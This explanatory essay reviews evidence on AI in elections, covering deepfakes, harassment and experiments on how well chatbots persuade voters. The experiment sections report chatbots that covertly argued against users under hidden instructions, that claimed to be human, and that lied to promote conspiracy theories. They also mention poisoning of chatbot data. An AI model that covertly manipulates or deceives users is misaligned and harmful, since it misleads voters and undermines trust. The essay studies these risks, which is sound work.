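This is the best evidence on private messages from any election in 2024, but it has gaps. The first model detected 98% of the pictures from one popular image generator but 49% of those from another, and the most realistic pictures were the hardest to detect. If every AI image had come from the second generator, the rate would still be about 1.4%. A larger gap is that the figure covers only images, while the fakes that caused alarm in Slovakia and New Hampshire were sound recordings. People who had something to hide may also have declined to take part.

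Researchers who count only deepfakes of politicians will also miss other kinds of AI propaganda. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that people working against disinformation in Taiwan and India had braced for deceptive fakes of candidates. They saw relatively few of these, but many other uses of AI. Just before Taiwan's election, for instance, videos with AI-made news presenters multiplied on YouTube.

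These counts show how much material there was and sometimes how many people saw it, but they don't measure its effect on votes. Nobody in Slovakia or New Hampshire had a comparison group of voters who had not seen it. Stockwell's phrase "no conclusive evidence" is therefore a weaker claim than that there was no effect. The small volumes limit how large an effect could have been, but they don't rule out a deception deciding a very close local race. Stockwell expects more danger in local contests, where fewer fact-checkers are watching and voters are less decided.

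Simon and Altay go further than he does. In July 2025, after reviewing this evidence and more, they concluded that the large effects predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that politicians willing to lie mattered much more than AI. They had already said in 2023 that the fears were overblown, which is a reason to check their reasoning, but the country studies they draw on are by many different researchers, who reached similar conclusions. In South Africa, for example, voters saw only a handful of AI-made fakes, most of them crude. America's intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

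The same review covers American campaigns' internal use of AI. A group aligned with the Democrats reported after the 2024 election that most campaign teams had used it to draft emails and social-media posts and to organise events. Many staff did not know how to do anything more ambitious, and their managers gave them little guidance. Some of the calm of 2024 may thus have been due to temporary inexperience.

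### Trust, denial and harassment

The Economist had said that voters might grow more mistrustful even if AI did not decide who won. The evidence on mistrust is thinner and less reassuring. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen a deepfake found all kinds of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But they saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not test them again later, so the effect may have been brief. Simon and Altay find little sign that AI has made people doubt information in general. They think people may instead rely more on the sources they already trust, which is more reassuring in a country with trusted newspapers than in one like Slovakia.

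Fear of AI may do some of the damage even when no deepfake is involved. In a survey of eight countries, 84% of people said they were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content. During the British campaign of 2024, a rumour spread that one parliamentary candidate did not exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and he received online abuse, according to Stockwell.

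The liar's dividend works in a similar way, except that the person who cries "fake" knows the material is real. Simon and Altay accept that the danger is real and that there is limited evidence of politicians gaining from such denials, but they doubt that AI adds much. Politicians have always denied embarrassing facts, and their success depends mostly on whether their supporters want to believe them. Investigators can also check a disputed clip against other footage of the same event, though this helps much less with a recording of a private meeting. Researchers have not yet shown that the excuse changed the course of any major political story, but few have looked.

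Harassment is the best-documented harm, and it does not depend on persuading anybody. People made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom said it left them distressed or feeling sick. Stockwell warns that more such cases could discourage women from standing. If that happened, AI would affect who wins elections by changing who runs, an effect that studies of voters would not detect.

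### After 2024

A 2025 survey cited by Simon and Altay found that American political consultants were using AI more often, though still mostly for routine office work.

CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, found that people used AI in the 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation, which is harder to debunk. It said that some political parties were making the problem worse, as were people who planted false material in the data that chatbots draw on.

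Wider use of AI does not prove that it changed more votes. Attempts to lower turnout, like the New Hampshire call, most need watching because they can work without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

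## Experiments on how well AI persuades voters

The Economist inferred from campaigns run by people that AI would find it hard to persuade voters. Researchers have since tested this directly by paying people to discuss politics with a chatbot, asking their opinions before and afterwards, and comparing any change with that of a control group. Under these conditions, people change their minds more readily than The Economist expected. Some of the evidence comes from Joshua Kalla, whose pooled field experiments on campaigning had been the best support for The Economist's premise.

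### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 5,198 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some of them chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, which argued in favour. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and more than half of each effect remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or claimed to be human. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

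The first experiment used a version of Claude from October 2024. A campaign using it in the last weeks before the American election would have had a tool about as persuasive as a good video. Later models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the least.

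Those experiments were about policies, but *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025 by Hause Lin and colleagues, was about candidates. During national elections in America, Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot promoting one side or the other, then measured changes in opinion and voting intention, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. After about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). That is about four times the usual effect of an advertisement, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

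An effect four times that of an advertisement may still be small. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research that put the average effect of campaign advertisements on vote choice at 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. A shift of 3.9 points on a scale also does not mean that 3.9% of voters switched, since a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

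### Facts, flattery and personal data

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal Science in the same month. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants moved about nine points more on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement, than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5.

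Information about the voter made the models hardly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, or used those details to pick the most promising reply. Together these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

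The August 2023 leader took comfort in personalised deepfakes being a remote prospect. These results are more reassuring, because they suggest that personalisation adds little to an argument even when it is available. They don't show whether the same is true of a fake video tailored to one voter. The experiments also measure only the value of knowing more about a person beforehand, because people tell a chatbot their objections during the conversation.

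Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening, were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. This counts against Harari's view that intimacy would be the most efficient weapon, although a nine-minute chat is too short to build much intimacy.

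Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by chatbots and rated 81% of them accurate, but the more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots in the Nature experiments were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, even when the researchers had told them to be truthful.

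### Champion debaters and the passage of time

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study of 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Most of the conversations concerned ten British policies, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points, which was not a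 significant improvement.

The AI won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false ones.

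The AI also persuaded people to give more money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by seven. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too. But the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act, so none of these figures translates directly into votes.

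Most of the change faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied about the policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them, though it is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Still, it is remarkable that a single conversation of about 14 minutes left any trace after so long, and the lasting effect makes it unlikely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

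### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, persuasion was the task. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions. The third also used the normal chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

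Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

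The one-point figure reflects both how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. Anyone trying to sway an electorate has to get the subject discussed and argue it well, so this figure is more realistic than the 21. It might be larger for a subject that people raise every day, such as the candidates in the last week of a campaign. Even one point could matter if a company slanted a chatbot that most voters used, but that is a different danger from the forgers and bots The Economist had in mind. Unslanted conversations seem harmless by comparison. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models told to argue a side persuaded people, while ordinary informative chats had no detectable effect.

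### Why elections stayed quiet

The experiments with willing listeners are consistent with AI's apparently small effect on the 2024 elections, because few voters that year had a long political conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The best-tested explanation for the difference is that participants in the experiments paid attention. In the Science study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. That implies the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, far more than one would expect from a post in a feed, and conversation added only about three more. Much of the difference between the laboratory and the feed must therefore come from participants actually reading the message.

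Getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics is hard. Yale researchers advertised on Facebook to 8,000 people, offering a dollar to anyone who would chat about politics with an AI, and 73 exchanged at least two messages with it, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). If opinion moved by 21 points among that 0.9%, it would move by only about 0.2 points among all 8,000. In the 2026 American midterms, one campaign that used AI to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but they thought the traditional methods were much easier to expand.

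The people in these experiments had also volunteered, and Tadepalli suspects that someone willing to take part does not hold the belief very strongly. That is plausible, but an experiment on volunteers can hardly test it. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outperformed human persuaders in nearly every subgroup they examined, but they warned that people who would refuse such a conversation might respond differently.

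Opinions on policies may move more easily than choices between candidates, as the minimal-effects hypothesis would suggest. There is some support for this: likely Trump voters' views of Harris moved by 3.9 points, less than half the average in the British policy experiments. But the experiments differed in country, model and question, and the larger effects in Canada and Poland show that views of candidates are not always so hard to change.

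The Economist's point that rivals would use the same tools might also explain the lack of disruption, but the Nature experiments do not test it, because they measured the effect of a chatbot arguing for one side at a time. Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the same effect in conversations about economics when people believe the chatbot is politically biased. A rival campaign could give either warning cheaply. But the AI in the Nature experiments swayed participants even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, they knew it would try to persuade them.

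### Argument and deception

Felix Simon co-wrote the 2025 review that found the fears of 2024 overblown. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot can do both at once if its reasons are false. A deepfake of a candidate offers no argument and depends on the audience taking it for a real recording.

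The chatbot experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the Slovak recording. AI beat the debaters by supplying dozens of claims over many minutes, which a forger can't do in a short audio clip. But a forger can get attention more easily, because people who would never discuss tax policy with a chatbot will listen to a scandal. The small German experiment on deepfakes measured trust in the media, so it does not show how much such a clip would hurt the politician in it.

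Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception more directly, though in conversation, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and allowed the models to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people trusted the AI more when it was promoting the conspiracy. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at misleading people, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. People who run their own models can avoid such safeguards, as they can avoid watermarks.

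Later corrections reversed the false beliefs. If the same is true of fake recordings, a quick rebuttal should limit the damage, provided it reaches listeners before they vote. Slovakia's ban on election coverage made that harder.
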